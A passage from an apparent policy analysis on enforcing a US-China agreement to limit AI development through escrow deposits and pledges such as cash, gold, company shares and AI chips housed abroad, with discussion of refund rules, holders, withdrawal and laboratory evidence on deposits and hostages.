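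Alternatively, the parties could tie the deposit to an index. Patell and Guest suggest that the amount in escrow could rise as the US economy grows. An index of economic growth would probably react too slowly to deter cheating. A new AI system could make defection far more attractive months before it visibly affected national output, and statisticians publish output figures with a further delay. An index of computing capacity would respond sooner, although it would not reflect improvements in algorithms.

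An index also lets a government delay payment by challenging the data, if it does not have to pay until the challenge is settled. The rule should therefore be that a party pays the disputed amount on time and gets it back if the challenge succeeds.

Combining the two rules seems best. The parties could set a schedule of minimum payments and use an index only to raise a payment above the minimum. A falling index would then never reduce the deposit, so a state could not get money back by hiding its progress. To keep the United States and China from each waiting for the other to pay, the holder could return the money from any round of top-ups in which either side failed to pay, while keeping all earlier deposits.

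### What a missed payment reveals

The holder of the deposits will always notice a missed payment, while inspectors may overlook a hidden training run. In the model of Salizzoni and colleagues, a missed payment leads to the same punishment as any other breach. That seems too harsh for a real government, which might pay late because Congress has not passed a budget or a financial crisis has left it short of foreign currency. Hovi and colleagues warn that countries with severe liquidity problems may be unable to pay deposits at all.

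Treating the missed payment as a warning would be better. Inspectors could visit the state's largest data centres at once, while the holder of the deposit suspended the state's right to a refund. If the money had not arrived after a month, the state would lose its deposit. The warning is useful only if it comes early enough. A month may be short compared with the time needed to build a data centre, but a state that already has hidden chips running could do a lot with them in that time.

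In the networks that Qazi describes, a provider that has lost part of its collateral cannot work again until it replaces the missing sum, so it loses income until it pays. But a treaty body cannot lock a government out of its own data centres. It could suspend privileges that the agreement grants, such as approval for medium-sized training runs, but a government about to defect would not care much about losing permission to do what it planned to do anyway.

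Regular payment is poor evidence of compliance. A state that is cheating secretly has a strong reason to keep paying on time until inspectors catch it or it no longer needs the agreement, because a missed payment would attract inspectors and the state hopes to get its money back. Required top-ups may still expose a government that plans to leave openly.

### When the money comes back

Patell and Guest point out that a state could wait for its deposit to be refunded and then do what the escrow was supposed to prevent. Salizzoni and colleagues return deposits only when the game is over and there is nothing left to gain by defecting. But the race to build powerful AI will not stop because an agreement has expired, so a refund on a fixed date would restrain states only until that date. That could still be worthwhile if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but both governments would spend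 the last months preparing to race.

Partial refunds during the agreement make sense only once the temptation to violate it has begun to fall, because each refund shrinks the deposit.

Patell and Guest also consider never returning the pledge. A defector would then have no return date to wait for, but a government would be unlikely to agree to give up a large sum of money forever. It would be more likely to accept if it could keep using the asset, as it might with AI chips housed abroad. An indefinite pledge also has to keep growing for as long as the temptation to defect does. Since the state won't get its deposit back even if it complies, the pledge deters defection only if the state would lose something else by defecting, such as the use of the asset.

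The other alternative they discuss is to return the money long after the state reaches a certain level of AI capability. If the United States were trying to reassure its rivals, the delay would give them a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up. Under the same rule in an agreement to limit AI, however, a state that complied might never reach that level and so never get its money back, while a state that broke the limits would reach it sooner.

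The waiting period would have to start with something both sides want, such as a joint finding that the limits are no longer needed. The delay would still be useful after that because it would keep money at stake while the parties raised the ceiling step by step, when a state might be tempted to move faster than the others.

Finke examines what such a finding could be based on. He compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training and rates them on criteria that include accuracy (whether they are met only when the danger has really fallen) and verifiability (whether everyone can tell that they have been met). The ratings are his own qualitative judgments. The last column of the table applies them to deposits, which Finke does not do.

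| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Effect if it also released the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Both sides can prepare to defect the day after |
| Safety research and society's readiness have progressed far enough | High | Medium | The money stays at stake while the danger lasts, but the holder may face a technical dispute |
| AI has caused no serious incidents | Medium | High | A rival could stage an incident to keep the money locked up |
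| The parties have set up a joint AI project | Medium | High | A state whose membership is required could delay everyone's refund |

Finke ranks accuracy first, the protection of national sovereignty second and verifiability third. For a deposit, verifiability deserves more weight. Governments can negotiate for months over whether to raise a limit on training, but the holder of a trillion-dollar deposit needs to know whether to release it. If the condition is vague, the decision will depend on which government puts more pressure on the holder.

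Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In the doubling example, a two-year extension would raise the bond needed from about $2.3 trillion in year 5 to about $9.4 trillion in year 7. The holder should keep the old deposit until the parties have paid the new one, because otherwise there would be a period with no deposit at stake.

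### Leaving the agreement

A state that cannot get its deposit back by waiting may try to leave the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, penalized only countries that stayed. A country that exceeded its emissions limit in the first period, from 2008 to 2012, had to make up the excess, plus a further 30% of it, in the second. Canada withdrew in December 2011, before the first period ended, and its environment minister said that staying would have cost $14 billion. According to Hovi and colleagues, Canada faced few or no consequences for leaving. They propose that a country that withdraws should forfeit some or all of its deposit.

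Applying this rule to AI would make states less willing to join, because they could not leave freely. Hovi and colleagues argue that a treaty needs incentives to join, to stay and to comply. If any of these is missing, states that want to avoid the burden will take advantage of it. A harsh exit penalty could therefore deter a state from signing at all, when it would otherwise have joined and left in year three.

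States also have legitimate reasons to leave. Finke supports a right of withdrawal mainly because a country outside the agreement might get enough chips to catch up with the members. His notice period of four months is fairly short for a treaty. In a study he cites, 28% of 86 agreements had notice periods that short or shorter. A member that left to keep up with an outsider would not have cheated, and taking its deposit would punish it for someone else's actions.

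Many arms control treaties let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the party itself decides whether they have. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty under such a clause in 2002. North Korea announced that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise the withdrawal. Finke rates this kind of condition low on both accuracy and verifiability. If North Korea had posted a bond, its holder would have had to decide whether the withdrawal was valid, a question governments have not settled in more than twenty years.

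Governments can also stop complying without formally leaving. Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, and accused the United States of violating it. If a rule mentioned only withdrawal, it would be unclear what happens to a state's deposit when it suspends participation. The simplest solution is to treat suspension as withdrawal.

A more flexible rule would keep the deposit locked for some time after a state leaves. The networks in Qazi's model do this with providers' collateral, which stays locked for a fixed period after a provider asks for it back. A state that left an AI agreement would recover its deposit at the end of the lock if it had stayed within the limits, and forfeit it otherwise. It could exceed the limits without penalty only if an independent panel had found that an outsider had already done so. The holder would then base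 its decision on the state's conduct rather than its reasons for leaving.

One weakness of the lock is that a state that has given notice will not pay further top-ups, while its temptation to defect keeps growing. If the temptation doubles every year, a deposit that only just deters defection on the day of notice is about 21% too small when four months' notice runs out. To keep deterring for two years, it would have to be four times as large from the start. The state would also have to let inspectors in throughout the lock so that the holder could tell whether it had stayed within the limits. A state that refused inspection after leaving should lose its deposit.

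## What to pledge and who should hold it

The calculations so far have used a pledge of money and a fixed chance that the holder collects it. But a state could also pledge gold, company shares or computer chips, and the choice affects how much it would mind losing the pledge. The choice also affects the holder's incentives, because a holder that would profit from the asset has a reason to accuse the giver (the state that posted the pledge) of a breach.

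### What made hostages work

Governments handed over people as security before they posted money. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) treats hostages as an answer to the common problem of making a promise that nobody has reason to believe. In one of his examples, a kidnapper would like to free his victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but would have every reason to talk once free. Schelling suggests that the victim confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or do such a thing in front of the kidnapper. The secret then serves as the hostage, because the kidnapper can reveal it if the victim talks.

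Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, models the idea as a game between two players. The second player may first post a hostage, which it loses only if it abuses the first player's trust. The first player then decides whether to trust the second, who honours or abuses that trust. As with a bond, trusting is safe if the hostage is worth more to the second player than the gain from cheating. This holds even if the hostage is worth nothing to the first player, as in Raub's simplest version.

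The other side needs to know how much the giver values the hostage. According to The Magna Carta Project, medieval rulers preferred sons to daughters as hostages and often insisted on legitimate birth, because a hostage had to matter to the giver. Schelling says a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he likes her. He sees the same difficulty in a Cold War version, in which every American five-year-old would attend kindergarten in Russia. He has no doubt that this would stop the United States from starting a nuclear war there, but he is not sure the Russians would be convinced.

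The historical record on hostages is hard to interpret. *Historical and Legendary Hostages*, a survey of the ancient world, counts about 35 revolts after 218 recorded handovers of hostages, or 16%. This low rate is weak evidence that hostages prevented revolts, because many of those who gave them were too weak to revolt anyway. Carthage put up with a neighbouring king's attacks while Rome held Carthaginian hostages, but according to the survey, military weakness alone might explain its patience.

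### A holder that would rather keep the pledge

In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson studied how companies use hostages to support trade. He reworked the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). Suppose a buyer wants a supplier to invest in equipment useful only for that buyer's orders. The supplier will charge more if the buyer can cancel freely, so the buyer offers a hostage that the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. The hostage is worth h to the buyer and αh to the supplier, where α is between 0 and 1.

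In the simplest version of the model, the best hostage is money, which is worth as much to the supplier as to the buyer (α = 1). It fully compensates the supplier for a cancellation, so the supplier can offer its lowest price. But a supplier that gets money when the deal fails may try to make it fail. It could withhold information or do only the minimum the contract requires, and the buyer would struggle to prove this in court. If the hostage only has to show that the buyer is reliable, choosing one that is worth nothing to the supplier (α = 0) avoids this danger. For the same reason, Williamson advises a king who is known to love two daughters equally to send as hostage the one his enemy would find less attractive.

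In an AI agreement, a low α seems right. A rival would welcome compensation for a breach, but money would help little if the defector gained a decisive advantage. Raub's game also shows that a pledge can deter without compensating anyone. Moreover, an arms agreement offers many chances to provoke a breach. For instance, a government could demand to inspect its rival's intelligence computers, then treat the refusal as a violation.

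Suppose the United States and China each hold a pledge from the other that the giver values at $146 billion, the bond needed in year 1 of the dollar example. Suppose also that the agreement is worth $40 billion to each country.

| What the holder gains for each dollar the giver loses | Holder's gain from inventing a breach ($ billion) | Defector's net loss if it keeps its rival's pledge ($ billion) |
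|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 106 | 0 |
| $0.50 | 33 | 73 |
| $0.10 | −25 | 131 |

The middle column assumes that a false accusation ends the agreement and that the accused state cannot retaliate. The last column covers a state that really does defect, loses its own pledge and keeps the one it holds. If both pledges are cash, the two amounts cancel out and the bonds do not deter defection. Rivals that hold each other's pledges therefore need to pledge assets worth much more to the giver than to the holder.

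The holder's incentive to invent a breach becomes harder to remove as the bond grows. By year 4, a pledge of $1,170 billion would be worth $117 billion to the holder at ten cents on the dollar, while the agreement would still be worth $40 billion. To remove the incentive, the pledge would have to be worth less than about 3.4 cents on the dollar to the holder.

### Testing the possible pledges

In an AI agreement, a designer should ask five questions about any asset.

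- Would the giver still mind losing it if AI made the giver far richer?
- Could the holder seize it before a defector finished a training run?
- Could the giver take it back by force, or easily replace it?
- Would the holder profit from keeping it?
- Does its value rise as AI improves, so that the giver owes fewer top-ups?

The answers below are rough judgments, and no asset does well on every question.

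| Pledge | Would a richer giver still mind losing it? | Quick to seize? | Could the giver retake or replace it? | Would the holder profit? | Does its value rise with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and reserves | Less and less | Yes | Easily, if it is the giver's own currency | Yes | No |
| Gold | Probably | Yes, once it is in the holder's vault | By force, or at market prices | Yes | Uncertain |
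| Shares in AI companies | Yes | Only if the giver does not control the register | Yes, by changing its own law | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips housed abroad | For a few years | Yes | By force, or by building more | Yes, unless they are locked | Yes, until they become obsolete |
| Model weights | Until a better model exists | Yes | It keeps its own copy | Yes, greatly | Yes |
| Unique cultural objects | Probably, but nobody can measure how much | Yes | Only by force | Usually little | No |

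Cash is the easiest pledge to seize, but it matters who issued it. The United States could replace forfeited dollars by creating more, though this would cause some inflation. Its rival would therefore prefer foreign currency, but the United States holds little of it. China's Treasury securities present the opposite problem, because forfeiting them to the US government would reduce that government's debt, so it would gain a dollar for every dollar China lost.

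To avoid the problem of growing wealth, Patell and Guest suggest pledging things that powerful AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. Gold partly fits, since even a very rich state could not quickly produce much more of it. But the United States keeps most of its gold in its own vaults, and if pledged gold stayed there, the pledge would be only a promise to pay.

Artifacts raise the problem of the king's daughter. Americans would be furious if their government lost the original Declaration of Independence, but nobody can say whether the government would give up a $400 billion advantage to keep it. The holder would also be reluctant to destroy it, so a defector that expected to win might expect to get it back undamaged. Pledging artifacts could add some public anger if a government breached the agreement, but artifacts cannot replace a large bond.

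Shares in AI companies would gain value roughly as the temptation to defect grew. At the November valuations of $1.2 trillion each for Anthropic and OpenAI, 10% of each company would be worth $240 billion in total, enough for the year 1 bond but not for the $292 billion due in year 2. But the US government would have to acquire the shares before it could pledge them. Both companies are also subject to US law, so a US government that had decided to defect could cancel the holder's shares, or move the researchers and models into a state project and leave the holder with shares in a company that had neither. The breach might also make the share price collapse just as the holder tried to sell.

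Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run, are probably the worst pledge. The state that pledges them keeps its own copy, so it would lose only its exclusive access to the model. A forfeit would also spread the capabilities that the agreement exists to contain. The holder would have a strong reason to invent a breach, because the weights of a leading model would be so useful.

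### Chips that the giver can still use

The most developed proposal for an AI escrow, by Patell and Guest, would back a US promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. That promise binds only the United States and limits how it uses powerful AI, whereas a mutual agreement would limit what both sides develop. Escrow has an advantage over a promise backed only by reputation because its penalty does not depend on American voters wanting to punish their leaders for deceiving a foreign rival.

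Patell and Guest favour AI chips as the pledge. The United States would house a large number of them in a country over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the United States broke its promise, the host might be able to seize or destroy the chips. The pledge would need no return date, because the United States could still use the chips.

Businesses already use pledges of this kind. Williamson cites the economist Benjamin Klein, who describes franchise companies that require franchisees to rent the land under their shops from the company on short leases. A franchisee can earn money from the site, but if it lets quality slip, the company can end the lease and the franchisee loses much of what it invested there.

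The parties would still have to decide how many chips are enough, and Patell and Guest offer no formula. A chip's purchase price is easy to look up, but a state that loses its chips also loses the work they would have done until it can replace them, and that lost work could cost far more when chips are scarce. On the other hand, chips lose value as they become obsolete. Suppose they lose a third of their value each year (an invented rate). A pledge of $73 billion in year 0 would be worth $49 billion a year later, when the bond has to be $146 billion, so the state would have to send another $97 billion of chips abroad in the first year alone.

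It might be easier to set the pledge as a share of each state's computing capacity. If both states agreed to keep 40% of their declared AI chips abroad, the pledge would grow whenever they built more, and nobody would have to estimate what a state would gain by defecting. The rule would not count hidden chips, though, and a defector would still have the other 60% of its declared chips at home.

Patell and Guest also warn that an aggressive state with powerful AI might take its assets back by force. As a partial remedy, they suggest that the holder destroy the assets as soon as it notices an attack on the rival. The aggressor would then have to strike the rival and the escrow at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

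This remedy would work differently in an agreement that limits development. An attack on another country is hard to miss, but a secret training run might give the holder no signal. If inspectors find a forbidden run early, the holder is in a strong position because the state does not yet have the AI system that might help it recover its chips. The holder's position is much weaker if inspectors find the run after it has finished.

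Patell and Guest call the mechanism speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today. They add that the mechanism may not have to reassure a rival completely. A rival that doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or whether the United States would abuse one, might need only a little more reassurance to decide against a preventive war.

### A shared data centre in neutral territory

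*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for agreements between states. A neutral country or international institution would run a data centre that both sides had inspected and continued to monitor. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The centre would mainly check a state's computations against the rules without revealing that state's secrets, but states could also use it to develop and run AI.

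The chips would then also serve as a pledge, because a state could not leave the agreement and keep all its computing capacity. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could gradually move more of their chips to neutral territory, in lockstep. This would address the problem of who commits first, since neither side would ever have much more at stake than the other. Schelling similarly advised splitting a large exchange into many small ones, so that each side risks only one instalment at a time.

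Harack and colleagues say construction could plausibly start immediately, but they know of no public solution to the security problems such a site would face. Each side might fear that an attacker would steal its data, and so might reserve the right to wipe or destroy the computers on its own authority. That right would be awkward if the computers were also a pledge, because either state could destroy the other's property before anyone ruled on a breach.

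Concerns about secrecy could also reduce the value of the pledge. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. To guard against this, the United States might use its foreign chips only for routine work and train its best models at home, so it would lose much less if the host seized the chips.

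The host could use the chips itself or sell them. Brookings notes that thieves can easily smuggle some specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200. One solution is to make the chips work only while they have a valid digital licence. If the host has the chips and somebody else issues the licences, seized chips are worth little to the host, but their loss still hurts the giver. This is close to the ideal pledge, provided the host cannot break the licence lock. Harack and colleagues expect locks on whole racks of equipment to be easier to get around than locks built into the chips.

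### The rival, a neutral state or an international body

A rival holding the pledge could seize it within hours, without anyone's permission. It would be the holder most eager to punish a real breach, but that eagerness would also make it the most likely to invent one. Cash is a useless pledge between rivals that hold each other's assets, as shown above, and neither government is likely to let the other control something as valuable as its AI chips. The rival could instead hold assets that are useless to it, such as locked chips, but it might still seize them during a dispute over something else, such as Taiwan.

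A neutral state has less reason to invent a breach, but more reason to fear retaliation for declaring one. By year 4 it would be holding $1,170 billion, more than most countries produce in a year, while a great power threatened it with sanctions or worse. The other members could promise to cover its losses if the defector retaliated. This would be better than letting the holder keep part of any forfeit, which would also reward it for inventing a breach.

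Giving the holder no choice would also help. Schelling observes that a negotiator with visibly inflexible instructions can resist pressure better than one free to compromise. If an independent panel ruled on breaches and the holder had to carry out its rulings automatically, threatening the holder would achieve less. A defector might threaten the panel instead, but a panel doesn't have an economy to sanction, and its members could vote in secret.

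After a forfeit, the defector may try to negotiate to get its pledge back. Schelling points out that a penalty payable to someone else is weaker if the recipient can join the bargaining. For example, a defector could offer its rival a new agreement in return for half the forfeited money. A government that expected such a deal would fear the penalty less. The parties could prevent this by destroying forfeited chips, or by dividing forfeited money among so many countries that the defector could not bargain with them all.

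Large data centres could also give a neutral host power of its own. Harack and colleagues see little danger of this with a small centre that only carries out verification, especially if there are several in different countries. Brookings is more worried about the large clusters used for advanced AI, because a host could exploit them in a diplomatic dispute and moving them would be expensive. A pledge has to be large to deter, so Brookings' concern seems more relevant here.

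An international body could hold the pledges, represent both sides and follow published rules. For cash, an obvious candidate is the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which already takes deposits from central banks. But the two states with the largest pledges would probably also be the body's most powerful members, and either could block its own punishment if it had a veto. The body would also have to store gold or chips in some country, which could seize them.

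The holder may also face *sovereign immunity*, the legal principle that protects a state and its property from foreign courts. Under US law, for example, a creditor generally cannot seize the reserves that a foreign central bank holds for itself unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived this protection. An agreement should therefore contain a waiver that the giver cannot withdraw. Governments can act without a court, as Western governments did when they froze Russia's reserves in 2022, but freezing an asset does not transfer its ownership.

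A simpler solution is for the giver to transfer ownership of the money at the start and keep only a right to a refund. After a breach, the holder would refuse the refund and would not have to seize anything. But the giver would take on more risk, because it could lose its money if the holder went bankrupt. It might also be unable to sue the holder, since international organisations usually have immunity. The agreement would need an arbitration panel that could order the holder to return a deposit it had wrongly kept.

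### Dividing control among several holders

Schelling mentions partners who tear a treasure map in half, or have one carry the gun and the other the ammunition, so that each needs the other. The holders of an AI pledge could do something similar with cryptography. Harack and colleagues describe systems in which several parties must cooperate to issue chip licences. If five parties each had a key and the system needed all five, any party could block a licence, and an attacker could stop all new licences by destroying one key.

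The size of the bond needed depends heavily on the voting rule. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each holder has an 80% chance of resisting the defector's pressure after a proven breach, and a 10% chance of voting to punish a state that has complied. Let s be the chance that the holders as a group forfeit the pledge after a proven breach, and f the chance that they do so when nobody has proved one. Wrongful forfeits weaken the deterrent, as mistaken punishment did earlier, so if future cooperation is given no value, the smallest sufficient bond is G/(q·β·(s − f)). The last column of the table uses the year 0 temptation of $50 billion, with the same chance of detection and weight for delay as before.

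| Votes needed for a forfeit | Chance of forfeit after a proven breach | Chance of a wrongful forfeit | Bond needed in year 0 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder decides | 80% | 10% | 94 |
| All of five | 33% | 0.001% | 201 |
| Any three of five | 94% | 0.9% | 70 |
| Any one of five | 99.97% | 41% | 111 |

Requiring three of five holders to vote for forfeiture makes it less likely than with a single holder that a complying state loses its pledge or that a defector keeps one. It also needs the smallest bond. Requiring all five votes protects a complying state almost completely, but a defector can then keep its pledge by frightening one holder. If a single vote were enough, a complying state would have a 41% chance of losing its pledge, and no government would sign.

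These figures assume the holders decide independently. Five countries that all depend on trade with China might all give in to Chinese pressure, which would make them little better than one holder. The holders should therefore include some that each great power would find hard to pressure. Each side could choose two and those four could choose the fifth, although that could leave the decision to one country that is very exposed to pressure.

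### When someone else destroys the pledge

Chips abroad are also exposed to wars unrelated to the agreement. On March 1, 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. They "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that came down nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, and Brookings adds that water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a prolonged recovery.

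Iranian state media said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because the site supported US military and intelligence operations. Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that is part of Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, but did not carry out the threat, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*. Such a site is hard to hide because it stays in one place and uses enormous amounts of electricity. Brookings says reinforced buildings and air defences are available but expensive, and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. It adds that no agreement with the host government can guarantee a site's safety.

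If those data centres had contained a pledge, a state that had kept its word would have lost it anyway. The state would then have had nothing at stake, and its temptation to defect would have been as strong as before. A hostile outsider, or a rival working through a proxy, could wreck an agreement this way.

Spreading the chips across several sites would preserve some of the deterrent if one site were lost. If a state kept $146 billion of chips in four equal data centres, losing one would leave $110 billion, enough to deter a temptation of $75 billion but not the $100 billion of year 1. To deter the year 1 temptation even after losing a site, the state would have to start with $195 billion. The sites should also be far enough apart that one regional war would not threaten them all, which is a reason not to put more than one in the Gulf.

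The agreement should specify who replaces chips that an outsider destroys. If the giver has to pay, it will insist on safe locations, but it may refuse to send more chips to a country that has just failed to protect them. Rebuilding would take months, so the giver could deposit cash in the meantime, which it can transfer within days and withdraw once the new chips are running.

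## What deposits and frozen assets have achieved so far

Economists have run experiments in which people put down deposits before deciding whether to cooperate. Governments have sometimes held a rival's land or money while waiting to see how the rival would behave.

### Deposits when everyone has to join

Many of the experiments use a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much to pay into a fund that benefits the whole group. Suppose five players have 10 each, and every 1 paid into the fund gives 0.4 to each of them, including the payer. Each ends with 20 if everyone pays in the full 10, and with 10 if nobody pays. But a player who pays in 10 gets only 4 of it back, so keeping the 10 leaves that player 6 better off, whatever the others do. Paying in the full 10 would become the better choice if any player who held back lost a deposit of more than 6.

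Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested refundable deposits in an experimental game. Players decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members chose their contributions, and those who kept their commitment got their deposit back. If too few joined, the members got their deposits back at once and the group played without an agreement. Groups achieved almost all the gains available from cooperation when the agreement needed every player to join, but deposits worked far less well, and sometimes disrupted cooperation, when it needed only some of them.

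The invented example suggests why. If all five must join, a player who refuses ends the agreement and gets 10 instead of 20. If three members are enough, each member gets 12 and each outsider 22, so everyone would rather be an outsider and may spend their effort trying to make the others join. In an earlier experiment without deposits, *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* (McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues, 2008) similarly found that groups provided more when everyone had to join. It also found that many members broke their commitments when they could.

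An AI agreement that takes effect only when both the United States and China have paid their deposits would meet this condition for those two countries, but not for others with enough chips to train an advanced model. Those other countries would be like the outsiders who get 22, and their advantage would grow as the members held back. The members could wait for every capable state to join, but then any one of those states could block the agreement.

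### Penalties that players could avoid

A penalty large enough to deter can still achieve nothing if the players choose what they promise. In *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) put 371 people from a Singapore university's volunteer pool into groups of three. In each of 18 rounds, each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units. A player earned 12 per unit but lost the round's earnings if a disaster struck. The chance of disaster was the group's total production divided by 100, then squared, so a total of 50 units meant a 25% risk.

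The group does best if each player produces 19.2 units. The risk of disaster is then 33%, and each player can expect to earn about 154. But a player who raises production to about 33.5 while the others stay at 19.2 can expect to earn about 194. If all three follow their own interest, each produces 25.8, the risk rises to 60%, and expected earnings fall to about 124 each.

After three ordinary rounds, some groups began making agreements. Each player pledged a maximum for the next three rounds, the group voted on the pledges, and each player then decided whether to join. In some groups, members who exceeded their pledge paid a fine of 8 for every extra unit, which the software collected automatically and divided equally among the members. In a group where all three joined, a violator got a third of the fine back and so paid a net 5.3 or so per unit, almost exactly what the first unit above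 19.2 was worth. The penalty would have been enough if everyone had joined and promised to produce no more than 19.2.

| | No agreement | Pledges only | Pledges with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average production | 23.5 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| Average risk of disaster | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| Average pledge | – | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Players who joined | – | 85% | 80% |
| Pledges below the player's earlier production | – | 33% | 19% |
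| Choices that kept to the pledge | – | 91% | 98% |

The penalties made players keep their pledges more often, but production did not fall. The average pledge was about two units higher than average production, so most players could keep their pledges without changing how much they produced. In groups where players also rated each other's conduct, 89% joined without penalties and 67% with them, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

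If the United States and China each chose their own limit on training, a bond could fail in the same way. Both could pick a limit above any training they planned, keep to it and get their money back. Scher and colleagues' draft avoids this by setting one ceiling for everybody. Even so, a bond gives each government another reason to argue for a high ceiling, because that makes forfeiture less likely. Negotiators should therefore settle the ceiling before they discuss the size of the bond.

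### Deposits too small to deter

A later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017), found that deposits could help even when they were smaller than the gain from breaking the agreement. Cherry and McEvoy interpret the deposit as a coordination device. Many people will cooperate if they expect others to, and a player who pays a deposit gives the others some reason to expect it. The scheme also remained highly effective when players were uncertain how much they would gain from the public good.

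This is encouraging for governments in a trust dilemma, where each wants to comply as long as the other does, because a small deposit could be enough to get both to comply. But the finding does not justify accepting an inadequate bond. According to Del Ponte and colleagues, two of three other experiments with penalties too small to deter found no significant effect on contributions, and the third found an increase.

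### Hostages in the prisoner's dilemma

Experiments on hostages test whether people understand the incentive that a pledge creates. Suppose each player in the earlier prisoner's dilemma has posted a hostage worth 3 and loses it by defecting. Defecting against a complier then yields 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from complying. Defecting against a defector yields −2, which is less than the 0 from complying. Each player therefore does better by complying, whatever the other does.

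In several experiments, Raub and Keren (1993, *Hostages as a Commitment Device*) found support for predictions of this kind. They also found evidence that players use *maximin* strategies, choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst result is 0 for complying and −2 for defecting, so a cautious player would comply without working out what the other is likely to do. That may matter between governments that know little about each other's plans, though it helps less if a government thinks the worst result is to comply while its rival wins.

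Raub concludes from these and later experiments that people cooperate much more when a forfeited hostage compensates the victim. In his game, rules fixed in advance determine when a player loses the hostage, so the other player cannot obtain it by inventing a breach. Governments can make false accusations, which is a reason to follow the earlier advice and choose pledges that are worth little to a rival holder. If the parties still want compensation, they should let an independent panel decide on breaches and cap the payment to the victim well below the size of the bond.

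Raub shows that posting a pledge can also reveal that a party is reliable, but only if posting costs an unreliable party more than a reliable one. A first deposit, like a top-up, may therefore expose a state that plans to defect openly, but not one that expects to cheat undetected.

### How far the laboratory results carry over

Players in the Singapore experiment earned an average of about US$8 for half an hour, and they would probably behave differently with everything they owned at stake. However, *A Public Dilemma* analyses a televised prisoner's dilemma with large stakes, in which players still cooperated 40% of the time without any deposit. Players who had earned more of the money at stake cooperated less, which is a bad sign for an agreement that asks the leading AI developers to hold back.

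The experiments probably differ from a rivalry between states more in their conditions than in the size of the prize. In the Singapore experiment, the payoffs followed the same formula in every round, everyone saw what everyone else had produced, and a violator could not refuse to pay. Salizzoni and colleagues point out that earlier deposit and hostage schemes take a single stake before play begins. Experiments on such schemes cannot show whether a player would add to the deposit when the temptation to cheat has just doubled. Laboratory players also could not win so decisively that the others could no longer enforce the rules. The experiments are good evidence that people respond to a pledge they are certain to lose if they cheat, but they give little reason to think a great power would ever face that certainty.

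### When inspectors cannot be sure

McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, starts from the premise that any penalty between sovereign states must be large enough to deter a breach and credible, meaning that the other parties would actually impose it. A deposit helps make a penalty credible because the state has already handed over the money. McEvoy sets out a simple model of such a scheme, then considers the effects of uncertainty, partial participation, reputation and imperfect monitoring, which matters because real inspectors will miss some breaches.

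Imperfect monitoring increases the bond needed, as calculated earlier. A deposit scheme also needs a rule for when inspectors cannot decide whether a state has cheated. In an invented example, when a state has cheated, inspectors prove it 50% of the time, remain unsure 30% of the time and wrongly clear the state 20% of the time. When a state has complied, they clear it 90% of the time and remain unsure 10% of the time. The table leaves out delay and assumes that the deposit holder always follows the rule.

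| Refund rule | Chance that a cheat loses the deposit | Chance that a complying state loses it | Bond needed against a temptation of $50 billion | Expected loss of a complying state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund unless inspectors prove a breach | 50% | 0% | $100 billion | $0 |
| Refund only if inspectors clear the state | 80% | 10% | $71 billion | $7 billion |

The second rule needs a smaller bond and gives a state a strong reason to let inspectors in, but it becomes much less attractive as the temptation grows. With a temptation of $800 billion, the bond would be about $1,140 billion, and a complying government would expect to lose $114 billion of it. If the agreement were worth $40 billion to that government, as in the earlier example, it would refuse to sign.

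Raub derives the same limit from theory. A party that can lose its hostage, such as a bond, by accident will not post one above a certain value, which depends on how much the party gains from cooperation. If a penalty grows with the stakes, inspections therefore need to become more accurate too. Otherwise the bond needed to deter cheating will eventually exceed the largest bond an honest state would accept. Refunding the bond in doubtful cases avoids this problem, but then a state can profit by making its conduct hard to judge.

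### The Rhineland after 1919

The Treaty of Versailles let the victors of the First World War hold German land as a pledge that Germany would carry out the treaty. Allied troops would occupy the land west of the Rhine, with bridgeheads on the other side, and would leave in three stages, after five, ten and fifteen years, if Germany complied. The treaty also set the penalties in advance. The Allies could stay longer if they lacked sufficient guarantees against German aggression, and could reoccupy the land if Germany refused to pay reparations.

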